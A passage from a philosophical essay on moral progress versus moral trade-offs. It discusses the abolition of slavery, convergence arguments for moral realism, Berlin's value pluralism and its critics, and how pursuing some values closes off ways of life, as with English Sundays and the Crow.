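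The objection has some force as a general warning, but Anderson has a good reply in this case. Freed people had lived under both slavery and freedom, and they did not ask to go back. Planters and British consumers had known slavery only as its beneficiaries. The evidence is limited because, as Gabriel points out, the archives preserve few of the freed people's own words, so historians have to infer their hopes largely from their actions. Still, those actions clearly indicate that they preferred freedom.

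The experiment also changed people's idea of freedom. Many white abolitionists had imagined it as the right to do plantation work for wages. In *The Quest for Free Labor*, Anderson (2014) compares Haiti, Jamaica and the United States and argues that in all three, freed people's struggles over the terms of their work gave them more freedom than those abolitionists' principles would have. If she is right, nobody in 1833 had a complete description of freedom, and people learned what it required partly by watching former slaves insist on it.

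After emancipation, planters wanted workers, and supporters of Britain's campaign against slavery feared that other countries would keep their slaves if the free colonies failed. *Emancipation to Indenture* presents the resulting migration of indentured labourers as a disagreeable way to support a basically humane policy. Hundreds of thousands of people, most of them from India, went to the Caribbean under contracts that bound them to an employer for years. The system was often harsh, but it was a lesser evil than slavery because the contracts ended and the workers' children did not inherit them.

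### What abolition gave up

Abolition imposed heavy losses, and not only on slaveholders. Chaim Kaufmann and Robert Pape (1999), in *Explaining Costly International Moral Action*, estimate that suppressing the Atlantic slave trade cost Britain an average of about 1.8 per cent of national income a year from 1808 to 1867, and that some 5,000 Britons died, including sailors on patrol. Most British taxpayers had never owned a slave, and they could have spent the money on things that no one would think wrong.

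These losses of real goods came with abolition, but they do not support the trade-off reading, because they did not show that freedom was incompatible with some other value worth keeping. A family that spends its savings on an operation for a child is poorer afterwards, but it still has all its values and can save again.

The slaveholders' losses were of another kind. A planter lost unpaid labour, and with it some of his income, leisure and standing. Income and leisure are goods, but he had them only by forcing other people to work. When a thief has to return a stolen car, he loses a convenient way to get to work, but hardly anyone would call this a sacrifice to be weighed in deciding what is just, because the advantage was unjust. The planter also lost the power to command and punish other human beings, which was not a good, whatever he felt about it.

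Some moral theories do count the planter's loss. A utilitarian, who judges actions by how much welfare they produce for everyone, gives the planter's disappointment the same weight as anyone else's. But the suffering of hundreds of thousands of slaves easily outweighs it, so the utilitarian still judges abolition to be an improvement. Abolition makes such a strong case for the progress reading partly because we can judge it without deciding whether unjust advantages count.

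Abolition does not seem to have closed off anything of value that people could have had only under slavery. A defender of the trade-off reading would do better to argue that the slaves themselves might have lost security. Slaveholders claimed that they looked after their workers in old age and hard times, when a Northern employer would have dismissed them. Many free workers of the period did have little security, and if slavery had really provided it, freedom and security might seem to have conflicted. But slaves were not secure when an owner could sell a child away from its parents or have a man whipped on a whim. A society can also support the old and unemployed without owning them, as many later did.

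How a society ends slavery also matters. Buchanan and Powell contrast the American Civil War, in which they estimate that around 700,000 combatants died, with abolition in the British Empire, which they say came about without bloodshed. But British abolition did involve bloodshed. Slaves rebelled in Jamaica at the end of 1831, and the authorities responded by putting hundreds of people to death. Gabriel counts such uprisings among the decisive causes of the 1833 Act. Buchanan and Powell hold that a change can still be progress, all things considered, even if achieving it does serious moral harm, though it is better to achieve it without such harm. Abolition in the United States was therefore not a mistake, although the war was a terrible way to achieve it.

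### The argument from convergence

Michael Huemer (2016), in *A Liberal Realist Answer to Debunking Skeptics*, argues that abolition is part of a long trend towards liberal values, by which he means recognising people as moral equals, respecting the individual and opposing needless violence and coercion. Over the last few centuries, much of the world has ended slavery, extended the vote to women, given up judicial torture and adopted democracy. He thinks genetic evolution is too slow to explain the trend, and that the peculiarities of particular cultures cannot explain why so many cultures have moved in the same direction. He concludes that the best explanation is that liberal values are correct and people have gradually come to recognise this.

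Agreement among societies on liberal values is stronger evidence of moral progress if they reached those values independently. The same is true of witnesses. If ten people separately describe the same blue car, there was probably a blue car, but if nine of them heard about it from the tenth, their agreement adds very little.

The historian Christopher Brown argues in an interview with 80,000 Hours that people in many civilisations questioned slavery, but that no lasting and successful moral campaign against it arose before the British one in the eighteenth century. If abolition had been inevitable, he would expect several such campaigns to have started independently. In *Making Sense of Moral Change*, Brown traces the British movement to circumstances created by the American Revolution and its aftermath. Abolition then spread partly by force. According to the Acton Institute's *Heroes and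 Monsters*, other European powers were "cajoled or coerced" into giving up the trade over the following decades.

This weakens Huemer's argument more than it weakens the case for abolition. A discovery can be real even if it depended on luck. Röntgen discovered X-rays because he happened to notice a glowing screen. Slaves in many times and places also resisted without help from British campaigners, so their resistance is closer to independent evidence against slavery than the treaties are, even if some of them wanted only their own freedom.

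Survey evidence is mixed, partly because "convergence" can mean either that countries are moving in the same direction or that they are getting closer together. Charlie Blunden's *Vindicating Moral Progress?*, on the Blog of the APA, describes results from the World Values Survey, which researchers have carried out for 40 years in almost 100 countries. Support for what the researchers call emancipative values, such as free choice, equal opportunity and tolerance of other ways of life, has risen in nearly every country. But the gaps between countries are very large. Average support in Sweden is three times what it is in Nigeria, and in a 2020 Pew Research Center survey, 94 per cent of Swedes said that society should accept homosexuality, compared with 7 per cent of Nigerians.

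In *Worldwide divergence of values* (2024), Joshua Conrad Jackson and Danila Medvedev analysed World Values Survey data from 76 national cultures between 1981 and 2022 and found that, overall, values had moved further apart. Values that emphasise tolerance and self-expression diverged most sharply, especially between rich Western countries and the rest of the world. Countries with similar incomes held similar values throughout the period, but geographical closeness became an increasingly strong predictor of similarity as neighbouring countries grew more alike.

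Both findings can be true, because countries can move in the same direction and still grow further apart if some move faster than others. Huemer could therefore say that the rich West is ahead and that others will catch up, but the data do not show that they will, and the growing importance of geography suggests that countries may be settling into regional patterns. The study also covers only forty years, while Huemer has centuries in mind. The disagreement it found was not about slavery, which hardly anyone defends today, so the study does not challenge the consensus on abolition.

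Even the common direction has more than one possible explanation. Blunden writes on the Blog of the APA that wealth, education and access to information predict a society's emancipative values better than its religion or location does. The philosopher Nicholas Smyth thinks this vindicates those values. He argues that we would not expect poor, isolated and uneducated people to make the most progress in mathematics, and he sees no reason why such conditions should be uniquely good for moral knowledge.

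But the same correlation also fits the trade-off reading. People who have savings and a pension depend less on their neighbours, so they may come to care more about choosing their own lives and less about loyalty to a group. On this explanation, wealth changes which values are easiest to live by, without necessarily improving people's moral understanding. Blunden allows that someone might think poverty, or life in a small and intimate community, teaches moral lessons that comfort does not. To decide between the explanations, we would need to know whether richer people have become better at noticing moral considerations of all kinds, or only those that suit their circumstances.

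The historian Seymour Drescher called slavery "the perennial institution", and for thousands of years most free people who considered the matter seem to have thought it permissible. That near-consensus was poor evidence that slavery was permissible, because it left out the slaves. Blunden treats wide agreement as good evidence that a moral judgement is justified, though further facts can defeat that evidence. Persistent disagreement likewise would not prove that neither side is right, since one side's view may turn out to rest on a false belief about the world.

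### Whether progress requires moral facts

Huemer uses moral convergence as evidence for moral realism. Hanno Sauer, in *Moral Teleology*, rejects this argument but still believes in moral progress. He holds that social change tends towards moral improvement, because societies can store what they learn in institutions and pass it on. He objects that societies never disagreed deeply enough for there to be much convergence to explain, whereas most critics of such arguments look for another explanation of the convergence.

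Some evidence points to widespread moral agreement. Blunden cites research by Oliver Curry and colleagues, who found that people in very different cultures value caring for relatives, returning favours, dividing resources fairly and respecting property. But slaveholding societies presumably held such values too, at least among the free. If so, the agreement was too general to settle who deserved fair treatment, which was the question abolitionists were fighting over. Societies could still have converged on an answer to that question, and a realist could ask why they did.

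Sauer has a stronger case for saying that progress does not depend on moral facts of the kind Huemer posits. A person can compare slavery with freedom by asking how the people affected live, what they accept when they have a choice, and which beliefs people still hold once their biases are corrected. Buchanan and Powell also judge moral reasoning by the conditions in which people do it, without assuming that good reasoning tracks independent moral facts. They add that even if such facts exist, people have been wrong about them so often that realists should treat any present list of moral truths as provisional.

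The metaethical question still matters in some cases. Slaves who had learned not to resent their position would be a problem for Anderson, as such people are for Kitcher. A realist can say that slavery is just as wrong when nobody complains, but Anderson's best evidence against it is that slaves resisted. She could reply that people who have never had a chance to refuse have not really accepted anything. That seems right, but someone then has to decide which kinds of acceptance count, and protest cannot settle that question in a society where nobody protests.

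## How values conflict

A defender of the trade-off reading needs cases in which people gave up something good because they could not keep it alongside what they gained. The planters of Jamaica are not an example, because they should never have had the advantages they lost. Isaiah Berlin thought such trade-offs were common, and that some would remain however wise or rich a society became.

### Machiavelli's two moralities

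As a student, Berlin assumed that every genuine question has one true answer, that there is a reliable way to find it, and that all the true answers fit together. In ethics, this would mean that someone who knew enough could describe the perfect life. He came to doubt these assumptions when he read Machiavelli, as he recalls in his essay *The Pursuit of the Ideal* (1988).

Machiavelli hoped to see a state like the Roman Republic again, which he thought would need bold, resourceful rulers and proud, patriotic citizens. He did not condemn Christians for admiring humility, the acceptance of suffering and indifference to worldly success. But he pointed out that people who lived by these virtues would never build such a republic, because ruthless men would trample on them. He preferred the Roman morality, but on Berlin's reading he offered no higher standard for choosing between the two.

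Berlin was shocked that both moralities seemed admirable. Most of us can recognise a kind of nobility in a citizen who glories in her city and would risk her life for its greatness, and in a nun who nurses the dying and thinks worldly glory is vanity. But nobody could fully be both, because she would have to despise the glory she lived for.

Part of this conflict depends on circumstances. A humble people might run a good republic in a more peaceful world, with no ruthless men to trample on them. But peace would not reconcile pride in worldly greatness with contempt for it, and Berlin's argument depends on this second conflict.

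Thirty years earlier, Berlin had described a similar conflict within politics in *Two Concepts of Liberty*. For Berlin, negative liberty is the area in which a person can act without interference from others. Positive liberty is being one's own master, which in politics usually means having a share in government. Suppose a town votes, after a fair debate, to close its only mosque. The town's Muslims had the same vote as everyone else, but they have lost the freedom to worship as they wish. A mild autocrat might have left the mosque alone but allowed no votes. Berlin thought people had good reason to want both kinds of liberty for their own sake, but that no society could fully provide both.

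Berlin noticed another conflict in the newly independent states of Asia and Africa. A citizen there might complain less about a rude official from her own nation than she had about a fair and gentle foreign administrator, because the official at least saw her as an equal. Berlin took this desire for recognition seriously, but he was reluctant to call it a desire for liberty. If people call every improvement in their standing "freedom", they may not notice when they have given up ordinary freedom to get it.

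Berlin blamed a great deal of political killing on the belief that all good things are ultimately compatible. Someone who is sure that a perfect society is possible, and that he knows how to achieve it, can justify almost any sacrifice for it. This is a good reason to fear such certainty, but it is not evidence that values conflict. A person could believe that all true values are compatible and still be cautious, because she thinks nobody yet knows how to combine them.

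Berlin does not make it entirely clear how strong his claim is. In *The Pursuit of the Ideal* he calls it a conceptual truth that some great goods "cannot live together". In the earlier lecture he relies mainly on the ordinary experience of having to choose between ends that seem equally important. Experience can show that two values have often clashed, but not that they always must. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Isaiah Berlin* finds many ambiguities in his pluralism, and the strength of this claim is arguably one of them. To establish that some values must clash, a pluralist has to explain why having a particular value in full excludes another.

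### Pluralism without relativism

Berlin denied that any morality is as good as any other, even if no higher standard decides between the proud citizen and the nun. By relativism he meant the view that causes such as class, social structure or genes inescapably determine what people think and value. He believed instead that people could see beyond their circumstances. A modern reader would probably not want to live among Homer's warriors, but she can understand why they prized courage and glory, and may find something splendid in those values herself.

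A relativist like Prinz could accept all this, since he can allow that people sometimes admire other cultures. Berlin therefore also needs his claim that values are objective, even though human beings created them. Melnyk (2021), in *An Interpretation of Value Change*, finds two grounds for this claim in Berlin's work. The first is the fact that people hold certain values, and the second is that human nature makes certain things seem good to them. The first ground would also make bound feet an objective value, because many Chinese families valued them. The second is more promising. People nearly everywhere need companionship and some control over their own lives, so culture alone is unlikely to explain why they care about friendship and freedom. The political philosopher John Gray, whom the Mises Review quotes, calls Berlin's position "objective pluralism".

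Berlin also thought no society should cross certain limits, whatever its other values. His examples of crossing them include declaring someone guilty without a trial, torture, ordering children to denounce their parents, and massacring a minority because it irritates the majority. He held that a normal human being could not easily do such things without revulsion. He accepted many ways of life as good, but none that depended on torture.

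Berlin says that people have accepted certain limits on how others may be treated for so long, and so widely, that the limits have become part of what we mean by a normal human being. Long acceptance is an awkward basis for them, because it would also have protected slavery and torture. Slavery was once widely accepted, and courts in much of Europe used torture as an ordinary part of criminal procedure well into the eighteenth century. Berlin does better when he says that the limits are grounded in human nature, because people who were tortured presumably always hated it.

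Heng defends pluralism on a different ground. She thinks we respect people's dignity by recognising the ways of life they find valuable, and infers that we should see values as equal and incomparable instead of measuring everyone by liberal ones. But we can respect people while thinking them wrong, as friends of different religions often do. Her principle would also protect the slaveholder's ideal of mastery unless someone decides which values don't qualify. She draws a parallel with medicine, where scientific doctors treat particular cells and organs, while practitioners of Chinese medicine try to restore the balance of the whole body. The parallel seems to help her opponents, because both kinds of treatment aim to make sick people well, and researchers can test whether they do.

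### Where conflicts come from

Some values conflict only because money is limited. A town may have to choose between a library and a clinic, but a richer town can have both.

Other conflicts come from institutions. In the early twentieth century, many British and American schools dismissed women teachers when they married. A woman who wanted both a career and a family usually had to give one up, and people could easily conclude that the two were incompatible by nature. After schools dropped the rule and childcare became easier to find, many women managed both, though often with difficulty.

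Some values also exclude each other by their nature, so neither money nor reform would help. *Isaiah Berlin's Critique of Idealism* (Schneiderman, 2014) discusses an address, delivered on Berlin's behalf at the University of Toronto, that gives spontaneity and planning as one example. A couple can set off for the weekend on a whim or prepare the trip for months, and either may be lovely, but they cannot do both for the same trip.

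We can find out where a conflict comes from by asking whether people would still have to choose if the shortage were removed or the institution changed. Sodoma, in *Functionalist Conceptions of Moral Progress and the Plurality of Ways of Life*, calls two moral outlooks incompatible when they require conflicting actions, but she warns that this does not show that people could never resolve their differences.

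The conflict between economic growth and limiting climate change, which Melnyk discusses, may be easier to resolve than it looks. Poor countries need energy for schools and hospitals, while future generations need a stable climate. Much of the conflict exists because coal and oil were for a long time the cheapest sources of energy. Where clean energy is as cheap, a country can power its hospitals without warming the climate. Some hard questions remain about who should pay for the switch to clean energy, but these are mostly about how to share the burden fairly.

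Only some of what the old village offered is compatible with the freedom to leave it. Neighbours helped one another partly because nobody else would, and pensions and public hospitals can now provide much of that help. But villagers also had a settled place among lifelong neighbours. Nobody can count on that where everyone is free to leave and many do, and generous public spending will not bring it back.

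Conflicts between values limit how much of history the problem-solving model can explain. A society that ends a shortage or reforms a bad institution has made progress in a fairly plain sense. But when two values exclude each other by nature, people can only decide how much of each to have. A later generation that decides differently may have found a better balance, but it has not solved a problem that earlier generations failed to solve.

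Such conflict does not rule out progress within each way of life. Sodoma agrees with Kitcher that progress need not make societies more alike. She cites David Wong, who thinks morality serves to help people cooperate and to help each person order her own conflicting inclinations. A society of villages and a society of cities might both get better at these things and remain very different.

### When liberty conflicts with itself

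Gray distinguishes conflicts between rival values, such as those of Machiavelli's citizen and those of the Christian, from conflicts within a single value. Heng illustrates a conflict within liberty with the closure of a steelworks in Youngstown, Ohio. When the United States Steel Corporation decided to stop production there, about 3,500 workers faced losing their jobs. They sued unsuccessfully to keep the works open.

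The company wanted the freedom to do as it chose with its property. The workers wanted the freedom to continue the lives they had built around the plant, and found that the owners could end that way of life at will. Heng therefore sees liberty on both sides. She finds the same conflict within equality, because the workers wanted an equal say in the future of a place where they had worked for decades, while the company wanted the same legal rights as any other owner. In her view, the court protected the owners by sacrificing the workers' liberty and their equal say.

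This is probably not a conflict within liberty. If liberty means the absence of interference, the company took none from the workers, who remained free to look for other jobs. They lost income, security and a good deal of power over their lives, which many people would consider just as bad as losing liberty. The conflict also depends partly on institutions. If a legislature required companies to give long notice before closing a plant, or to offer it to the workers first, both sides might get more of what they wanted.

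A society that valued only liberty would still face trade-offs. If everyone at a public meeting may speak whenever they like, for example, hecklers can drown out the speaker, but if the chair silences the hecklers, they lose some of their freedom to speak. Even a chair who cares only about free speech may not know what to do. According to a Hoover Institution review of John Gray's *Two Faces of Liberalism*, Gray thinks that every liberal system runs into conflicts that no appeal to liberty can settle. He criticizes the American philosopher John Rawls, who wanted everyone to have the greatest equal liberty and hoped to avoid ranking one kind of liberty above another.

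Gray also wants political philosophers to focus less on conflicts among individuals' personal plans and more on conflicts between whole ways of life. He concludes from pluralism that liberal institutions "can have no universal authority", since other regimes may make room for values that liberal societies lack. The Mises Review agrees that no way of life can include every value, but rejects the rest of the argument. Gray's inference does seem hasty. A regime that tortures its critics violates one of the limits that Berlin thought applied everywhere, even if it has closer families and more religious devotion than any liberal society. Liberal institutions may be the best protection against such abuses, even if they are not the only good institutions.

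### Regret and incompatible virtues

In "Conflicts of Values" (1979), written for a volume in Berlin's honour, the English philosopher Bernard Williams examined what remains of a moral claim after someone has rightly acted against it. Suppose a woman has promised to give a speech at her best friend's wedding, but her son has a serious accident that morning. She stays with him and has no doubt that she should. But she is still sorry about the wedding, and thinks she owes her friend an explanation and perhaps some way of making it up to her. If the accident had cancelled the promise, she would have nothing to make up for.

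Williams had contrasted moral conflicts with conflicts of belief in an earlier paper, "Ethical Consistency" (1965). When a traveller who thought her train left at five learns that it leaves at six, she drops the old belief without regret. But a promise can keep some of its force even when breaking it was right. Williams thought that in the worst cases, a person may do the best thing available and still have wronged someone.

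This regret, which some philosophers take as evidence that there are several basic values, is weaker evidence than it looks. A father with one spare ticket to the circus may regret leaving his daughter at home, even though she misses the same kind of fun that her brother gets. A utilitarian could also say that the woman's regret is useful, because people who break promises without regret tend to break too many. Regret also does not show that a choice had no right answer, since the woman is sure that she chose correctly. Williams's examples do show that a loss can be real even when it was right to accept it.

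Joseph Raz argued in *The Morality of Freedom* (1986) that kinds of character can conflict as well as choices, because some good lives require virtues that one person cannot combine. He thought nobody could have all the virtues of both a nun and a mother. This is partly for lack of time, but also because a good mother puts her own children before other people's, while a nun may try to give herself equally to everyone who needs her. Raz added that some virtues tend to make people intolerant of other virtues. A quick, decisive manager may find a patient, careful colleague maddening, even if their firm needs them both.

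*Singular praise for a pluralist*, a Times Higher Education review of Gray's book on Berlin, reports that Gray found Raz and Berlin agreed that values are plural but disagreed about liberty. Berlin valued freedom from interference for its own sake, whereas Raz valued it because it contributes to an autonomous life, which he thought also requires a range of worthwhile options.

Virtues that exclude each other in one life may be compatible in a society, which can contain both nuns and mothers. This limits what we can conclude about history from Raz's argument. The argument supports the trade-off reading most directly where a way of life depends on most people sharing it, as village life did. A few women, by contrast, can live as nuns even in a city of unbelievers.

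### Values that people hold at each other's expense

Psychologists have studied which values people find hard to hold together. In 1992, Shalom Schwartz published a study in which participants in 20 countries rated how important various values were as guiding principles in their lives. He sorted the values into ten types and arranged them in a circle, with similar motives, such as tradition and conformity, close together and opposed motives on opposite sides. Achievement and power are opposite benevolence and universalism, his term for concern for the welfare of all people and of nature. Self-direction and stimulation are opposite security, conformity and tradition.

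In experiments published in 2009, Gregory Maio and colleagues tested what happens when somebody's values change, which ratings collected at one time cannot show. In one, they led participants to change how important they considered one set of values. Neighbouring values on the circle then changed in the same direction and opposite values in the other direction, while values about a quarter of the way round stayed much the same. In another, they unobtrusively reminded some participants of achievement and others of benevolence. Those reminded of achievement did better at a puzzle but were less helpful to the experimenter, and the reminder of benevolence had the reverse effect.

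These results should be treated with some caution. Other psychologists have repeated many experiments that rely on subtle reminders and failed to find the original effects. Researchers often adjust each person's ratings for that person's average, to allow for people who rate everything highly. After this adjustment, some ratings have to fall whenever others rise, so part of the apparent opposition may come from the adjustment itself.

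Even flawless experiments would not settle whether values are incompatible, because they would be evidence about people's motives. A student concentrating on a puzzle may not notice that the experimenter needs help, but she could finish the puzzle and help afterwards. Achievement and kindness compete for her attention without being incompatible by nature. People can also feel no conflict while wanting things that nobody could have together. For example, someone may want to know how every film ends and also want to be surprised.

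We also cannot use Schwartz's circle to judge which values deserve a place on it. Power is one of his ten types of value, but the planters' attachment to it did not make it a good.

### Dworkin's reply

Ronald Dworkin, an American legal philosopher, disagreed with Berlin about whether values conflict. As Melnyk explains, Dworkin argued in *Justice for Hedgehogs* (2011) that genuine values support one another, and that we can understand each only in light of the others. On his view, if two values seem to conflict, we have probably misunderstood at least one.

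Dworkin gives the example of a colleague who asks for comments on a manuscript that is not very good. Honesty seems to require saying so, but kindness seems to forbid it. Dworkin would have us think harder about what each value requires, because we may then find that the same reply satisfies both. It may not be kind to let a colleague embarrass himself in print, and honesty may not require mentioning every clumsy sentence.

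Melnyk thinks this approach also describes moral change better than Berlin's. She sees growing concern about the climate as people gradually extending values they already had, such as equity, to new matters such as emissions, whereas on a view like Berlin's it looks like a clash between the values of older and younger generations. Her account resembles Moody-Adams's, in which progress is a deeper understanding of old concepts, and it probably fits many reforms.

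Liberty and equality are a harder case. Suppose a surgeon pays a large part of her income in tax, which the government spends on schools in poor districts. Berlin would say that she has lost some liberty for the sake of justice or equality, and that this may well be worth it. He thought the law must restrain the liberty of the strong because people care about justice as deeply as they care about liberty, not because liberty, properly understood, includes the restraint.

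Dworkin defines liberty as only the freedom that a government would do wrong to take away, rather than the freedom to do whatever one likes. A law against murder does not deprive a would-be murderer of any liberty, so there is no loss of liberty to weigh against the lives it saves. Similarly, if the surgeon's fair share is what she has left after a just tax, the tax does not reduce her liberty. Dworkin interprets equality as equal concern for everyone's life, together with respect for each person's responsibility for her own. A government that forced people into jobs to level their incomes would fail to show that respect, so it would not be serving equality.

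Dworkin's argument is persuasive about murder and about abolition, since it explains why we need not weigh the planter's lost power against the slaves' freedom. It is less convincing when the people who lose out wanted something good. Parents might save for years to pay for a tutor for their daughter, giving her an advantage over classmates whose parents have no savings. A government that wanted equal opportunities might then ban private tutoring. Dworkin could deny that liberty and equality conflict here by saying either that the ban violates liberty, so true equality does not require it, or that the ban is just, so the parents lose no liberty.

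But suppose the ban is just. The would-be murderer had no legitimate interest in killing anyone, whereas the parents had an excellent reason to help their daughter and now cannot do so in the way they planned. Dworkin could reply that they have suffered a loss without suffering a wrong. That may be true, but they have still given up one good to get another, which Berlin claimed we sometimes have to do. Dworkin's method works best when the question is what people owe one another. It helps less when a woman is deciding between a convent and a family, because she could reinterpret both ideals for years and still have only one life in which to follow them.

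## How pursuing one value closes off others

A woman who chooses a family over a convent gives up one good life for another, but her daughter can still choose either. If hardly anyone enters a convent for a few generations and the last convents close, a young woman who would have made an excellent nun cannot become one. Foreclosure happens when a way of life stops being a real option because a society has pursued values that exclude it, often without anyone deciding that it should end.

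### How a way of life disappears

Until 1994, the law kept most large shops in England and Wales closed on Sundays. Parliament then let them open for six hours, largely so that people could shop and trade when they liked. Everyone was still free to spend Sunday at church or with relatives, but shops need staff, and the staff may need buses and childcare. A family may give up its Sunday lunch when a parent has to work, and a choir may stop meeting if its singers are often at work. People who grow up afterwards may not miss the old Sunday, because they have only known Sunday as a day when the shops close early.

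A person can take Sunday off, but she cannot by herself keep up the old Sunday, when nearly everyone she knew was free too. In *The Morality of Freedom*, Joseph Raz argued that most of the goals around which people build their lives depend in this way on "social forms", meaning shared practices and the attitudes that go with them. Nobody can be a lawyer in a society without law. Raz thought the same was true even of birdwatching, because anyone with good eyes can look at birds, but being a birdwatcher requires a society that recognises watching animals as a pastime. He allowed that people can vary the practices they inherit, but not that they can do without inherited practices altogether.

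If Raz is right, an option can disappear without anyone forbidding it. For example, a gentleman can no longer restore his honour by shooting a rival in a duel, because nobody would think he had restored it, and few people regret that. So before we count the disappearance of an option as a loss, we have to ask whether the way of life was worth having.

People may stop asking this once they believe they have settled a moral question. *Neglected moral phenomenon and limits of current explanatory models*, a talk abstract from Washington University in St. Louis, describes how this belief keeps them from developing other moral ideas, so that a change that liberated people can also limit them. Heng adds that reformers have to be fairly certain of their goal, because constantly questioning it might paralyse them. That certainty makes it easy for even well-meaning reformers to overlook what they are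 displacing.

### Rawls on loss without injustice

John Rawls wanted institutions that would be fair to people with very different ideas of how to live, but he accepted that even these would close off some good ways of life. In *Political Liberalism* (1993), he agreed with Berlin that there is "no social world without loss", because every society's culture and institutions will suit some ways of life too poorly for them to survive there.

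Some ways of life, such as a slaveholder's, conflict directly with justice, and a just society will forbid them. Others are permissible but lose their followers. Rawls's example is a religion that can survive only if it controls the state and suppresses its rivals. It would slowly die out under freedom of worship, and Rawls did not think its followers could complain of injustice.

He was more regretful about religious communities that want to live apart from the modern world. He thought the state should require fairly little of their children's schooling, mainly that the children learn their rights, including that leaving their religion is not a crime. He admitted that even these lessons might lead some of them to leave. A society can therefore help end a way of life while treating everyone who lives it fairly.

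Rawls's claim that there is no social world without loss does not show that any particular loss was unavoidable. A council that closes a village school to save money, for example, cannot use the claim to excuse the closure.

### Lives that people can no longer live

Bernard Williams defined a real option more exactly, as a way of life that a group's members could take up in their actual circumstances without losing their grip on reality or deceiving themselves on a large scale. In *Ethics and the Limits of Philosophy* (1985), he wrote that the lives of a Bronze Age chief and a medieval samurai are not real options for us. A man in modern Osaka can learn swordsmanship and study the samurai's code, but he has no lord to serve, and the people he meets will treat what he does as an unusual hobby. Williams doubted that even a band of enthusiasts could recreate the samurai's life.

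Williams noticed that people can often move in only one direction. Many surviving traditional societies could become modern, but a modern society cannot go back. So if villagers move to the city and never return, that may not show that they prefer the city, because the village they left may no longer exist. The freed people's choices in the Caribbean are better evidence of what they preferred, because the planters would gladly have taken them back.

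He also thought there is much less point in calling a distant way of life good or bad when nobody could now adopt it, though he suggested that judgements about justice might be an exception. This view is risky when one way of life closes off another, because a society could destroy a good way of life and then find that it no longer made much sense to ask whether that life had been good.

Closed options occasionally reopen. For well over a thousand years Hebrew had almost no native speakers and survived mainly in prayer, scholarship and writing. Then, in the late nineteenth century, Jewish settlers in Palestine began raising children in it, and millions of people now speak it as their first language. This was possible because generations of Jews had kept studying Hebrew texts. But nobody could have revived the way of life of ancient Israel along with the language.

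### What became of courage among the Crow

In *Radical Hope* (2006), the American philosopher and psychoanalyst Jonathan Lear studied what it is like to live through having a value closed off. The book is about the Crow, who hunted buffalo on the northern plains of the United States and fought the Sioux and the Cheyenne for territory. A Crow warrior could show courage by planting a "coup-stick" in the ground during a battle, which committed him not to retreat past it. He could also "count coup" by touching an armed enemy with the stick before harming him, which brought more honour than just killing him.

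By the mid-1880s the buffalo were nearly gone and the Crow had moved to a reservation, where the American government forbade them to fight other tribes. Their last great traditional chief, Plenty Coups, later told his life story to a white writer, Frank Linderman. He said that his people's hearts fell to the ground when the buffalo went away, and that "after this nothing happened."

Much did happen, as the Crow took up farming and Plenty Coups travelled to Washington to defend their land. But Lear suggests that Plenty Coups was expressing more than sadness, and meant that nothing people did still counted as an event in the terms by which the Crow had understood their lives. A young man on the reservation could still push a stick into the ground, but doing so no longer defied an enemy. Even cooking a meal had once helped prepare people to hunt and fight, and it no longer did. Pretty Shield,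 a Crow medicine woman, told Linderman that she was trying to live a life she did not understand.

The Crow had known courage through these acts, so they found it hard to say what a brave person would now do. Lear thinks Plenty Coups found an answer with the help of a dream he had as a boy. In it, strange spotted animals replaced the buffalo, and a storm flattened every tree in a forest except the home of the chickadee, a bird that learns by listening to others. The elders took this to mean that white people would take over the plains, and that the Crow should learn from the mistakes of tribes that had fought them. The Crow became allies of the United States, and in old age Plenty Coups urged the young to get an education.

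Lear calls Plenty Coups's attitude "radical hope", meaning hope for a good future that a person does not yet have the concepts to describe. He argues that it was courageous, because courage in a general sense is facing risks well for something worthwhile, and Plenty Coups faced the risk of going on without knowing what a good Crow life would be. In 1921 Plenty Coups laid his war bonnet and coup-stick on the Tomb of the Unknown Soldier at Arlington.

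Courage as a general virtue survived among the Crow, at least in Plenty Coups, but not in the form that earlier Crow would have recognised. People live by particular forms of a virtue, so the loss was greater than it may seem to someone who values courage only in general. A boy who had practised for years to count coup could not simply transfer his ambition to doing well at school.

Lear relies heavily on the words of one old man, which reached Linderman through sign language and interpreters. Other Crow may have felt differently. The Crow also revived some of their lapsed practices. They had given up the Sun Dance, a major religious ceremony, in the 1870s, but in 1941 they learned a version of it from the Shoshone.

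The Crow lost their way of life because a stronger society took it from them, not because they traded one value for another, and most of that loss was unnecessary. American officials wanted peace between the tribes, for example, but peace did not require hunters to slaughter the buffalo or settlers to take the land. One part of the loss looks less avoidable, because a people cannot have lasting peace and also a form of courage that depends on war. Even if the Crow and the Sioux had made a lasting peace on their own terms, young men would have had no enemies on whom to count coup.

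### Heng's dual character of moral change

Heng thinks that moral change always has a "dual character". When people act on one value, they neglect and sacrifice others that conflict with it, so the gain is inseparable from the loss and, she says, even sustained by it.

She argues that the problem-solving model hides this because philosophers who use it only trace a liberal value such as freedom through time, and count the change from violating it to honouring it as progress. She wants them also to examine the rival values people held in a single period, and what happened to those who lived by the losing ones.

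One of Heng's examples is the argument over abortion. In 1971 the philosopher Judith Jarvis Thomson defended abortion by asking what a pregnant woman has a right to do. In 1979 Kathryn Pyne Parsons preferred the approach of the feminists who ran an abortion service called Jane and encouraged women to ask what an abortion would mean for the kind of life they wanted. Heng accepts that arguments like Thomson's contributed to the legalisation of abortion, but she thinks they kept the debate within terms that a patriarchal society could accept.

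This example shows neglect more clearly than sacrifice. People neglect a value when they fail to pay attention to it, which they can often correct later, and they sacrifice a value when they cannot have it together with what they chose. Having a right to an abortion doesn't prevent a woman from asking what would make her life meaningful, and may give her more reason to ask. Heng tends to treat neglect and sacrifice as the same, but only sacrifice supports her claim that the gain and the loss are inseparable.

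Her description of her opponents is also questionable, because Kitcher's inquiries start from the complaints of the people affected, who need not be liberals. In the abstract of Heng's later paper on the dual character of moral change, listed on PhilPeople, problem-solvers advance "morally significant values" instead of liberal ones. This is fairer to Kitcher, but it weakens the accusation, because if any morally significant value can count, so can faith and community.

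### When one theory wins

Van de Poel notes that others have compared moral change with scientific revolutions. Heng makes the comparison to show what can be lost when one view wins out. The American historian of science Thomas Kuhn argued that scientists usually work within a "paradigm", a shared framework that guides which questions they ask and which answers they take seriously. Astronomers who followed Copernicus could eventually build Newton's physics, but they gave up Aristotle's theory of space, which held that places themselves have the power to move objects towards where they belong. Kuhn saw a similarity between this theory and Einstein's general relativity, in which the shape of space affects how objects move. On Heng's reading, in succeeding, the astronomers neglected an idea they might have learned from.

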